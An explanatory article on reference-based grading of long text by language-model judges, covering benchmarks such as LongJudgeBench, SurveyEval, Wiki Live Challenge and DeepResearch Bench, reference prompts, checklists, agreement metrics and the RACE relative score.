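# Using a human-written reference as an anchor when a language model grades long text

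## How a language model grades long text, and what a reference is

In reference-based grading, a large language model reads a piece of writing together with a second document on the same task and rates the writing against that document. The model is called the judge, the piece of writing is the candidate, and the second document is the reference. Either an expert or a language model may have written the reference. Researchers have tested both kinds, and a result for one does not automatically hold for the other. In reference-free grading, the judge sees only the task and the candidate.

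Developers use language models as judges because careful human readers are expensive. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which eight graduate students each compared 90 pairs of generated medical reviews, at a total cost of about 58,000 yuan. At the stated pay of roughly 100 yuan an hour, each student spent about 50 minutes on each pair. Developers who want to compare many versions of a system cannot afford that much human reading each time.

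### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the original task, the candidate and an instruction on the form of the verdict. It may also contain a reference, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria the judge must apply. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation, and a program extracts the verdict from the reply. One simple prompt comes from LongJudgeBench, the test set that Chen and colleagues built to check judges of long text. This prompt contains the task, the article, and instructions to act as a strict expert evaluator and give an overall score from 0 to 10, but it doesn't describe what a 5 or an 8 looks like.

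Suppose the task is to write a survey article on finding leaks in city water mains. In pointwise grading, the judge reads one survey and gives it a score, say 7 out of 10. In pairwise grading, it reads surveys A and B and picks the better one, or a tie if the prompt allows it. In listwise grading, it reads four surveys together and ranks them, say A, C, B, D.

Pointwise grading takes few calls to the judge, but the scores tend to bunch together. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 score short passages of machine translation from 0 to 100. Without a reference, about 60% of the scores were exactly 95, and adding a human translation to the prompt only lowered that to 53%. Pairwise grading forces the judge to choose between close texts, but it takes many more calls, since four texts make six pairs and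 fifty make 1,225.

The order of the texts can also affect a pairwise verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of very similar chat answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They recommend running every comparison in both orders. Pairwise verdicts also don't always produce a consistent ranking, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) lists this non-transitivity as an obstacle. Listwise grading avoids the contradiction, but all the texts must fit into one prompt, which limits its use when each is tens of thousands of words long.

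### What makes long text hard to grade

Most of what researchers know about judges comes from short answers. In seven earlier test sets that Chen and colleagues tabulate, the average candidate length ranges from 94 to 446 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In LongJudgeBench, the average is about 9,250. Grading a survey of that length requires checks that a paragraph doesn't need. The judge has to identify missing subtopics, even though nothing in the text marks the gaps. It has to assess whether the sections are in a sensible order and whether a claim in one section agrees with a figure several sections later. It also has to distinguish depth from length, which may be the hardest of these tasks because headings, background and confident discussion of neighbouring topics can all look like depth.

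One of their cases shows the last problem. A user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst in Gaussian, a chemistry program, when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. That uncertainty was the whole difficulty. The candidate, about 12,000 tokens long, explained Gaussian's field commands at length, moved on to another program, and spent only a few sentences on orientation. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

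In a second case, the user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a technique that the AI company Anthropic had recently released. The candidate answer used about 14,000 tokens, mainly to describe an older form of streaming. Qwen3-Max did not distinguish the two and scored the answer 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. The judge lacked a piece of knowledge here, whereas in the chemistry case it rewarded breadth that missed the question. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the prompt included a reference in either case, so the cases illustrate these errors but do not test whether a reference would prevent them.

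### Three jobs for a reference

In the water mains example, suppose a language model has written a 9,000-word survey of leak detection. A hydraulic engineer has published a survey on the same subject, and the judge receives both. The engineer's survey can help the judge in three separate ways.

The reference can serve as an answer key. The candidate states that listening devices find leaks equally well in iron and plastic pipes, but the engineer explains that plastic deadens the sound, so the devices must be placed closer together. A judge without firm knowledge of pipes can catch the error by comparing the two passages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references for factual tasks like this one, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. An accurate account of Streamable HTTP could have served the same purpose in the streaming case.

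A reference can serve as an example of good work. The candidate describes eleven leak detection methods one after another, at equal length, and every sentence may be true. The engineer groups the methods by pipe material and weighs the leaks each one misses against its false alarms. Nothing in the engineer's survey contradicts the candidate, but it gives the judge an example of a comparison of methods, so the judge can detect that the candidate lacks one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes a reference partly in these terms, as a target for both coverage and correctness that discourages a preference for wordy answers.

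It can also serve as a fixed point. The prompt declares the engineer's survey to be worth 8 out of 10 and asks where the candidate stands beside it. The judge finds the candidate clearly weaker and gives it 6. Next month it grades another system's survey against the same document and gives that one 7, and the two numbers now have a common point of comparison. A reference in this role is an anchor, and a score expressed in relation to the anchor's own score is a relative score. (Anchoring bias, the pull that a number already seen exerts on a later estimate, is a separate matter in spite of the name.)

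A single document need not be good at all of these. If the engineer wrote the survey in 2015, it may be a poor answer key for recent sensors but still a good example of structure. A checked list of facts about pipes would be a good answer key but a poor example of structure. An anchor doesn't have to be excellent, as long as its level is known and it stays the same. Confusing these uses can lead to grading errors. For example, if the candidate has a sound section on finding leaks by satellite, which the engineer left out, a judge that treats the reference as a complete answer key may deduct points, even though the engineer's omission isn't evidence that the section is wrong.

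### From word overlap to model judges

Automatic grading of text began with counting the words a text shares with human-written references. BLEU became the usual measure for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced measures that count the word sequences and word pairs a machine summary shares with ideal summaries written by people. Such counts can give a low score to a text that means nearly the same thing as the reference. For example, if the reference reads "the sensors miss leaks in plastic pipe" and the candidate reads "plastic mains hide leaks from the sensors", the candidate contains only one of the reference's six two-word sequences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, object that references cannot account for every good way of saying something. References are also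 expensive because people must write and check them, as *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) points out.

Early model judges therefore mostly dropped the reference. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade news summaries using only the article and a list of criteria. Its scores followed human ratings far more closely than ROUGE did, with a rank correlation of 0.51 against 0.19 for the single-word version of ROUGE. A few teams tested judges both with and without a reference. When Kocmi and Federmann ranked translation systems by GPT-4's average scores, the ranking matched the human one on 89.8% of pairs of systems with a human reference and 87.6% without, compared with 70.8% for BLEU. In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) added a human-written summary to an otherwise identical prompt for ChatGPT, and the average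 correlation with human ratings fell from 0.425 to 0.402. On short texts like these, a human reference added little when the judge was a language model. Neither result shows whether a reference would help with a survey article, where the judge has much more to miss.

References came back into use in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chat questions, but for a narrower purpose. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve simple arithmetic problems and still misgrade answers to them. Asked for the price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, it correctly answered $280 on its own. When it was judging an answer of $295, it added up the same three subtotals, got $295, and marked that answer correct.

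Their remedy was to have GPT-4 answer the question separately, then paste that answer into the judge's prompt as the reference. The prompt tells the judge to first compare both candidates with the reference and correct any mistakes, then name a winner or a tie. Another version asks for a score from 1 to 10 for a single candidate. In a test of only ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt. Telling it to solve the problem first, in the same reply, reduced the failures to 6, and the separate reference reduced them to 3. The machine-written reference was a few lines long and served only as an answer key.

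### How researchers test a judge

Researchers test a judge by measuring how closely its verdicts match human ratings, which are scores or preferences given by people, or by experts when the subject requires expertise. Suppose experts and a judge both score four surveys of leak detection from 0 to 10. Survey C is the long, padded one.

| Survey | Human rating | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank |
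|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the text that humans rated higher. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy this way, as do many other studies. The four surveys make six pairs. The judge gets A–B, A–D, B–D and C–D right but A–C and B–C wrong, so the agreement is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing would give about 50%.

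Kendall's tau uses the same pairs. It is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that gives (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, with 0 meaning no relation. Spearman's rho has the same range but uses the differences between ranks. With no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. The differences here are 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares sum to 6, so rho = 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so survey C, with a difference of 2, contributes 4 of that 6.

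Judges produce many ties, so ties need careful handling. Suppose the judge had given both A and B an 8. In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues count a tied verdict as wrong unless the human ratings also tie, so agreement would fall to 3/6. They also use tau-b, a version of Kendall's measure that adjusts the denominator for ties. Here it would be (3 − 2)/√(6 × 5), or about 0.18.

Raw agreement also makes a judge look better than it is when few verdicts are possible, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is calculated from how often each side uses each label. Suppose a survey passes if it scores 7 or more. The experts pass A and B, and the judge passes A and C. They agree on A and D, half of the four, but two graders who each pass half the texts at random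 would also agree half the time, so kappa is 0. If the pass mark is 5 instead, both pass A, B and C and fail D, so kappa is 1. Four texts are far too few for a real test, but kappa depends on the pass mark in larger samples too.

*Inference Scaling for Bridging Retrieval and Augmented Generation* (2024), for example, reports a kappa of 0.87 between GPT-4 and the majority vote of three annotators. The task was to mark 100 short answers right or wrong against known solutions, which is very different from grading a survey article.

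A grading method can be good enough to rank two report-writing systems and still be unreliable on any single report. Kocmi and Federmann averaged GPT-4's scores over all of each translation system's output before ranking the systems, so errors on single passages largely cancelled out. On single passages, GPT-4 reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.36 to 0.38 with the same human references.

Human ratings are noisy, which limits how high we can expect any of these numbers to go. Excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual experts on 85% of votes about chat answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. This doesn't mean GPT-4 is a better judge than the experts. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

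## Ways of giving the reference to the judge

A developer can give an expert's document to the judge in several ways. The simplest is to paste it into a pointwise prompt beside the candidate and ask for a score. The developer can also ask the judge which of the two texts is better, or turn the expert's document into a checklist and give the judge that instead.

### A human survey as the anchor

In *SurveyEval*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) grade machine-written academic surveys with a pointwise judge. They argue that judges given only a rubric are too lenient and give nearly the same high marks to systems of very different quality. They therefore show the judge a human-written survey on the same topic as a "high-quality anchor". The judge then scores the candidate from 1 to 5 on eight criteria: coverage, structure, relevance, synthesis, critical analysis, originality, depth and veracity,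 which here means keeping facts apart from opinions and hypotheses.

The test set has 38 topics, 20 in computer science and 18 in other sciences. Each system receives the title of a published survey as its task, and that survey later serves as the reference.

Zhao and colleagues do not print the judge's prompt or name the judge model. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, includes a prompt of the same general kind. It contains the task, the reference and the candidate, and instructs the judge to rate the candidate with a single whole number from 1 to 10 "based on how well it compares to the reference response". It lists accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness as things to consider, and describes the reference as a high-quality answer to use as a benchmark. The prompt does not set a rating for the reference itself, so one judge might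 treat it as a 10 that no candidate can beat, and another as an 8 that a better candidate can pass.

In *SurveyEval*, ScienceOne scored highest, with an average of 4.14 in computer science and 4.36 in the other sciences. SurveyGo followed with 3.99 and 4.34. The general-purpose writing models Kimi and GLM scored between 3.2 and 3.6, and Chengpian scored lowest, with 2.53 and 2.63. Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems built for writing surveys do best, but SurveyX, also built for surveys, scored 2.77 and 2.76, below both general-purpose models. ScienceOne comes from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zhao works.

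Zhao and colleagues claim that the human survey gives "clearer separation among systems", but they never ran the same judge without it, so the gap of 1.6 points between the best and worst systems in computer science might have been just as wide. A wide gap is also only useful if the systems are in the right order, and they collected no human ratings to check that.

Their grading of outlines comes closest to a test of judging with and without a reference. Zhao and colleagues gave the judge no reference for outlines because they thought comparing a short outline with a human one would be too rigid. In computer science, five of the seven systems scored within 2.2 points of one another on outlines, out of a maximum of 30. On full surveys, which were graded with a reference, the same five systems were 1.4 points apart on a 5-point scale. A working anchor would produce this wider spread, but the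 outlines may simply have differed less than the surveys did. Scores for relevance also bunched near the maximum even with the human survey in the prompt. ScienceOne averaged 5.00 across all 20 computer science topics, and SurveyGo averaged 4.95.

*SurveyEval* uses the human survey a second time, to check each candidate's bibliography. ScienceOne cited about 91% of the sources in the human bibliographies, and about 84% of the sources it cited appeared there. For SurveyX the figures were 77% and 75%. This check lowers a candidate's score for citing a good paper that the human authors overlooked.

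A prompt can also combine a whole reference with a detailed rubric. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, gives the judge the case, a reference solution and the candidate, always in that order, without saying who wrote the candidate. The rubric follows the steps of a German legal opinion: state the question, define the legal term, apply it to the facts, and give the result. These steps carry 90 of the 100 points, and a program converts the total to the 0–18 scale of German law schools. The rubric specifies what the judge must score, and the reference gives an example of each step for the case. Chen and colleagues also include this combination among their settings for judging long text.

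### The human article as an opponent

A pairwise judge can compare the candidate directly with the reference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with Wikipedia articles in *Wiki Live Challenge*. They wanted references that people had written and reviewed, because some earlier tests of research-writing systems rate candidates against a machine-written report, as the scoring method RACE does. They chose 100 of 304 articles from March to December 2025 that had passed Wikipedia's "Good Article" review, favouring those with many sources and a deep structure. Eleven systems then wrote articles on the same subjects and were told not to consult Wikipedia.

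The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the two texts as "Article 1" and "Article 2". Nothing in the prompt identifies the human article or presents it as a standard. The prompt then lists a group of criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines. For each criterion, the judge must name a winner, with no ties allowed, and give a short reason. There are 21 criteria on good writing, 10 on neutrality and 8 on breadth. Each group has its own prompt, so three prompts produce 39 verdicts.

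A candidate's score is the percentage of the 39 criteria that it wins. If it wins 12 and the Wikipedia article wins 27, it scores 12/39, or 30.8%. A system's score is its average over the 100 articles. Every criterion counts equally, so the 21 criteria on writing make up 54% of the score and the 8 on breadth only 21%. The published figures confirm this weighting. The research agent built on Gemini 3 Pro won 60.81% of the writing criteria, 46.10% of the neutrality criteria and 67.12% of the breadth criteria, and (21 × 60.81 + 10 × 46.10 + 8 × 67.12)/39 gives its overall score of 58.33.

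The table shows six of the eleven systems that Wang and colleagues tested in December 2025. A score above 50 in the first column means the system won more criteria than the human articles did. The last column comes from a separate measure, in which one model lists the facts in the Wikipedia article and a checker looks for each fact among the ten most relevant statements in the candidate.

| System | All criteria won (%) | Breadth criteria won (%) | Wikipedia facts covered (%) |
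|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.33 | 67.12 | 28.83 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.62 | 59.88 | 20.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.18 | 59.88 | 30.76 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.08 | 45.75 | 25.12 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 15.05 | 30.25 | 22.73 |
| Deep Researcher | 2.28 | 3.75 | 5.62 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. The Gemini 3 Pro agent won two-thirds of the breadth criteria with articles that contained less than 29% of the facts in the human ones. Part of the gap arises because about 23% of the agent's statements cited the Wikipedia page it was supposed to avoid, and Wang and colleagues removed these before counting facts. A candidate can also be broad by covering facts that the human article leaves out. But the judge may also have assessed breadth without checking which facts were missing, even though it was given the human article.

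The ban on ties creates another problem, because some criteria don't apply to most articles. One warns against the phrase "survived by" when describing a person's death, and another discourages titles that join two alternative names. The judge had to name a winner on both criteria even for the one article of the 100 that is about parasitic ants. With nothing to compare, it can only guess or use its overall impression of the two texts. Many other criteria are Wikipedia style rules, such as avoiding the word "recently", so the score partly measures how well a text would fit on Wikipedia.

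To check the judge, Wang and colleagues had annotators with PhD-level training compare ten pairs of articles on all 39 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 83.59% of these 390 decisions, GPT-5 on 80.67%, and the weakest of six judges on 72.31%. Averaged over the eleven systems, the Wikipedia article won about 71% of the judge's verdicts, so if the annotators favoured it as often, always picking it would have matched their decisions about 71% of the time. The 390 decisions also come from only ten pairs, so they are far from independent. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the articles for the annotators but don't mention doing so for the judge, even though order can sway a pairwise verdict.

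### What the prompt says about the reference

The Wikipedia judge receives no instruction about how to use the human article. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, by Kejian Shi, Yixin Liu and colleagues, tests how much such an instruction matters. It uses 1,385 pairs of outputs with human preferences, from five datasets of chat answers, instruction-following tasks and summaries. Eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged every pair in both orders. The results concern short outputs and references written mostly by GPT-4o.

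The table gives each prompt's accuracy, which is its pairwise agreement with the human preferences, averaged over the five datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of the same prompts with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Prompt | Instruction about the reference | Eleven judges (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | No reference | 72.3 | 86.9 |
| Ref-Free | No reference | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar-Ref | None; the reference is simply there | 74.0 | 86.3 |
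| HREF-Ref | Compare on instruction-following, naturalness and facts | 74.8 | 84.8 |
| RefMatch | Pick the output more similar to the reference | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| RefEval | Check facts against it and use it as an example of success | 79.1 | 87.6 |

LLMBar-Ref and HREF-Ref are prompts from earlier work. LLMBar-Ref includes the reference under a one-line label, but its evaluation rules never mention the reference. The eleven judges reached 74.0% with this prompt, hardly better than the 73.3% they reached when it contained references they had written themselves. A better reference adds little if the prompt doesn't explain how to use it.

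Shi and colleagues wrote the RefEval and RefMatch prompts. In RefEval, they describe the reference as effective and factually correct. They tell the judge to check each output's facts against the reference, work out what makes the reference successful, and then consider how closely each output matches it. They also discourage material that goes beyond the reference. In RefMatch, they ask the judge which output is more similar to the reference, and warn that shared words don't count as a match if the output fails to do what the task required. Under both prompts, the judge returns only the label of the preferred output.

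The fairest baseline for RefEval is the team's own Ref-Free prompt, because the two share much of their wording. RefEval's accuracy is 5.4 points higher than Ref-Free's and 6.8 points higher than the basic prompt's. Some of this gain depends on how the prompt tells the judge to use the reference. A variant called RefEval-Rules gave the judge the same reference with four general rules, only one of which concerned the reference, and accuracy fell by almost four points to 75.2%.

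Weaker judges gained the most. Compared with Ref-Free, RefEval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly worse with RefEval. The gains also varied by dataset. On LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse output has an attractive tone or format that might mislead a judge, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.9%. On the MT-Bench chat answers, RefEval reached 76.7%, compared with 76.5% for an older reference-free prompt.

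When GPT-4o was the judge, RefEval beat the basic prompt by only 0.7 points, and RefMatch trailed it by 2.3. GPT-4o had written these references itself, so they could add little new information. The instruction to reward similarity may even have led it to reject good answers that took another approach.

In a smaller test, a member of the team corrected 23 of GPT-4o's references in the adversarial dataset without seeing the outputs to be judged. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. That probably overstates the benefit of the editing, because the team had picked the 23 cases from ones GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the new references could not turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

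The same instructions also helped in pointwise grading, which is closer to the design of *SurveyEval*. Shi and colleagues had the judge score each output from 1 to 5 and treated the output with the higher score as the preferred one. Across the eleven judges, accuracy rose from 67.8% with a basic prompt to 73.6% with the pointwise version of RefEval. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together, it rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

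RefEval would need changes before use on a survey article. Its rule against material beyond the reference makes sense when the task has a short, definite answer, but in a survey it would penalise sound additions such as the section on satellite detection. A second rule calls for brief answers without explanation unless the task requires one, which suits few surveys. Another method, RevisEval, leaves the instructions unchanged and has a model adapt the reference to the candidate.

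Shi and colleagues then used RefEval in training. A small model judged its own answers against references from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. After this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.1 on the AlpacaEval benchmark and 58.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 67.5 and 53.8 when it judged its answers without references during training.

### A checklist in place of the document

In all the designs so far, the judge reads the reference. A developer can instead write a checklist from the expert's document and give the judge that. According to *DRBench Pro* (2026), benchmarks for research reports use expert reports, Wikipedia, machine-generated criteria or graphs of research to define what a report should contain.

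*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLEAR, a method that reduces the model's text and the human-written reference to a checklist before comparing them. The benchmark has 1,050 examples from 11 professional tasks, such as summarising a lawsuit or writing a clinical note, each with a reference. Experts designed or guided the rubric for each task. The rubric for lawsuit summaries has 26 items, including the cause of action and the remedy sought, and the same items apply to every lawsuit.

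For most tasks, GPT-4o first extracts whatever the human reference contains on each item, or writes "N/A" if there is nothing. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, then does the same for the candidate. Finally, GPT-4o compares the two lists one item at a time, without access to either full document. It decides whether the reference's entry contains everything in the candidate's entry, and whether the reverse is true.

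Suppose one item in the water mains example is the effect of pipe material. The engineer's entry reads "plastic deadens the sound, so the devices must be closer together", and the candidate's reads "plastic deadens the sound". The item counts towards precision because the engineer's entry contains everything in the candidate's, but it doesn't count towards recall because the candidate's entry lacks the point about spacing. If six out of ten items count towards precision and three towards recall, the final score (F1) is 2 × 0.6 × 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.40.

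The best of the eleven models in the 2025 test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged an F1 of 26.8 out of 100. On the task with the longest references, writing the statement of facts for a court case, every model scored below 8. The models still wrote something on more than 67% of the required items, and Ruan and colleagues warn that such texts can look expert even when their content is wrong. The strict matching probably also lowers the scores, since an entry loses its recall point if it omits a single detail from a long passage by an expert.

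Their checks of the method were encouraging but limited. On two tasks, GPT-4o's extracts from the references were more than 90% faithful and complete. On four tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely when comparing items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.89. These checks tested the steps separately, but not whether the final scores match an expert's opinion of the whole text. The human-written references are also mostly short. They average fewer than 500 tokens in nine of the eleven tasks, and only the court statements, at about 5,150 tokens, come near the length of a survey article.

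CLEAR spares the judge from comparing two long documents at once and identifies which items a candidate missed, but it loses whatever the items don't mention. The engineer's survey may be valuable because each section prepares the reader for the next, but a list of extracted facts doesn't preserve that order. The judge can also miss a contradiction between two sections of the candidate if the rubric covers neither passage.

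Other benchmarks take the checklist items from the expert's document, so every task has its own list. DeepResearch Bench II does this with investigative articles by experts, as the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes. Its 132 tasks have 9,430 items, or about 71 each, covering recall of information, analysis and presentation. A model extracted and checked the items, people revised them, and experts then spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, or about two and a half minutes per item.

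*ResearcherBench* (2025), a test of systems that answer questions about current AI research, has people write the items from a list of key insights. A grader must be able to pass or fail each item without looking at the others, and each item should concern a concept rather than a particular example. If the engineer illustrates the problem of plastic pipes with one city's experience, an item that requires a mention of that city would fail a candidate that made the same point with another city. An item such as "explains why plastic pipes make listening devices less effective" would accept either example.

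A language model can do the whole conversion, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies medical and scientific questions with short answers. A model reads the reference answer and writes a checklist for that question, typically of seven or eight items, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, the judge marks each item as met or not, and the score is the total weight of the items met divided by the weight of all items. The weights are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the other version, the judge sees the whole checklist and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

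Two of their examples show what can happen when a reference answer is converted into a checklist. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The checklist makes that dose an essential item, so any error or debatable choice in the reference would become a requirement for every candidate answer. In the other example, the reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the checklist's seven items comes from that sentence. The model added the rest from the question and its own knowledge, including a requirement to discuss solubility constants.

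Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that checklists a model writes from its own knowledge tend to cover surface qualities such as clarity. They have a model search the web for facts and common mistakes before it writes the items, so the checklist has outside support even without an expert's document.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared checklists with whole references, but only for training models. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using scores from a GPT-4o-mini judge, and varied what the judge received. They then tested each trained model on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark.

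| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question and the candidate only | 23.9 |
| A whole reference answer | 31.7 |
| A machine-written checklist, made without the reference | 32.0 |
| A human-written checklist | 34.8 |
| A machine-written checklist, made from the reference | 35.9 |

Models trained with the checklist made from the reference scored 4.2 points higher than those trained with the whole reference. The checklist made without the reference did about as well as the whole reference, so the checklist format alone doesn't explain the advantage. But these scores measure the trained models' answers, and a judge that is useful for training may not be the one that agrees best with human ratings. HealthBench itself grades answers with physician-written checklists, which may favour a model that learned from checklists. The reference answers in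 this line of work came from experts or stronger models, and the texts were far shorter than a survey article.

A second experiment measured the judges' accuracy. For about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues paired an answer that medical practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered version. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a checklist than without one, and more often still when the checklist came from a reference answer. The smallest judges improved most. No judge in this experiment read the whole reference, so it doesn't show whether judges are more accurate with a checklist than with the reference itself.

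## How the comparison becomes a score

When a judge reads a candidate beside a reference, it can score both texts, and a formula can turn the two scores into one relative score. RACE, which Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed in *DeepResearch Bench*, works this way. It grades deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports on what they find. Google's agent, Gemini Deep Research, wrote the references, so the test results for RACE concern machine-written references.

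### Why relative scores can be steadier

An absolute score depends on how strict the judge is, so the judge may give the same survey an 8 in one call and a 7 in the next. Scores also cluster when research reports are graded one at a time, as Du and colleagues saw in preliminary experiments. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that judges most often gave such reports an 80 or an 85, even when they differed clearly in quality.

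The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the mathematics of comparison in 1927, in a paper called "A Law of Comparative Judgment". He assumed that a person's impression of an object varies from one occasion to the next around an average, and that the person prefers A to B whenever the impression of A is higher. If the impressions follow normal distributions, the probability of preferring A is

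P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

Here μ is the average impression of an object, σ is its standard deviation, ρ is the correlation between the two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Comparing two surveys can be more reliable than scoring them separately because the judge's two scores are correlated. Suppose survey A deserves one point more than survey B, and the judge's score for each has a standard deviation of one point. If the two scores vary independently, the judge puts A ahead 76% of the time. Now suppose half of the variance comes from how strict the judge is in a particular call, and the judge reads both surveys in the same call. Strictness then shifts both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. The correlation is 0.5, and the judge puts A ahead 84% of the time.

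The judge scores text A and the reference in one call, then text B and the reference in another. Subtracting the reference's score from each text's score removes the effect of the judge's strictness in that call, but it adds the judge's error in scoring the reference, once for A and once for B. Let β² be the variance of the judge's strictness between calls, and ε² the variance of its error on a single text. If A and B are each scored alone in separate calls, the difference between their scores has an error variance of 2β² + 2ε². With the reference's score subtracted, the error variance is 4ε².

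An anchor used this way therefore helps only if β² is larger than ε². In the example the two are equal, so the anchor doesn't help and the judge still puts A ahead 76% of the time. If strictness made up 80% of the variance, that figure would rise to 87%. This calculation assumes that the reference doesn't change how well the judge reads the candidate. RACE divides instead of subtracting, but it has the same trade-off.

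Researchers used references as numerical anchors for human raters long before they used them for language models. In magnitude estimation, the experimenter assigns a number to a reference sentence, say 100, and a rater who finds another sentence twice as good gives it 200. RankME, which Novikova and colleagues published in 2018, has people rate several texts at once, against the reference and against one another. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes its use in a contest between systems that turn structured data into short texts. The organisers chose RankME to compare 20 systems and a baseline, partly because it had made human ratings significantly more consistent. That evidence comes from crowd workers rating short texts against a reference whose number was fixed, whereas in RACE the judge also sets the reference's number.

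### How RACE works

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Experts with a PhD or at least five years of senior experience proposed the tasks. The judge first writes a rubric for each task. Every rubric has the same four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The judge proposes weights for these dimensions several times, and RACE averages the proposals. The judge then writes specific criteria within each dimension and gives them weights that add up to 1.

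Next, a cleaning step removes citation formatting, because long or complicated citations can distort the scores. The judge, originally Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task, the candidate, the reference and the full list of criteria, then scores both texts on every criterion. For each text, RACE combines these scores into one score per dimension and then into a total.

In the water mains example, the judge might write two equally weighted criteria for insight. One asks whether the survey weighs missed leaks against false alarms, and the other whether it explains how pipe material affects the sound. If the candidate scores 10 and 8 on these, its score for insight is 9.0. If the reference scores 7 and 8, its score is 7.5. The full calculation might look like this:

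| Dimension | Weight | Candidate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Insight | 0.40 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Readability | 0.10 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Weighted total | | 8.8 | 8.0 |

The relative score is

S_final = S_tgt / (S_tgt + S_ref)

where S_tgt is the candidate's total and S_ref is the reference's total. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. This candidate gets 8.8/(8.8 + 8.0), or 52.4. A weaker candidate with a total of 7.2 gets 7.2/(7.2 + 8.0), or 47.4. A candidate that matches the reference gets 50.

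A score F corresponds to the ratio S_tgt/S_ref = F/(100 − F). In the original test of 16 systems, OpenAI's agent averaged 46.98, or about 89% of the reference's total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search scored lowest, at 28.48, or about 40%. Gemini Deep Research averaged 48.88, close to the 50 one would expect when a system is compared with its own earlier reports.

Du and colleagues compare RACE scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. The comparison is only roughly right, because a score of 45 means the candidate's total is 82% of the reference's, and a candidate with 90% of the reference's total would score 47.4.

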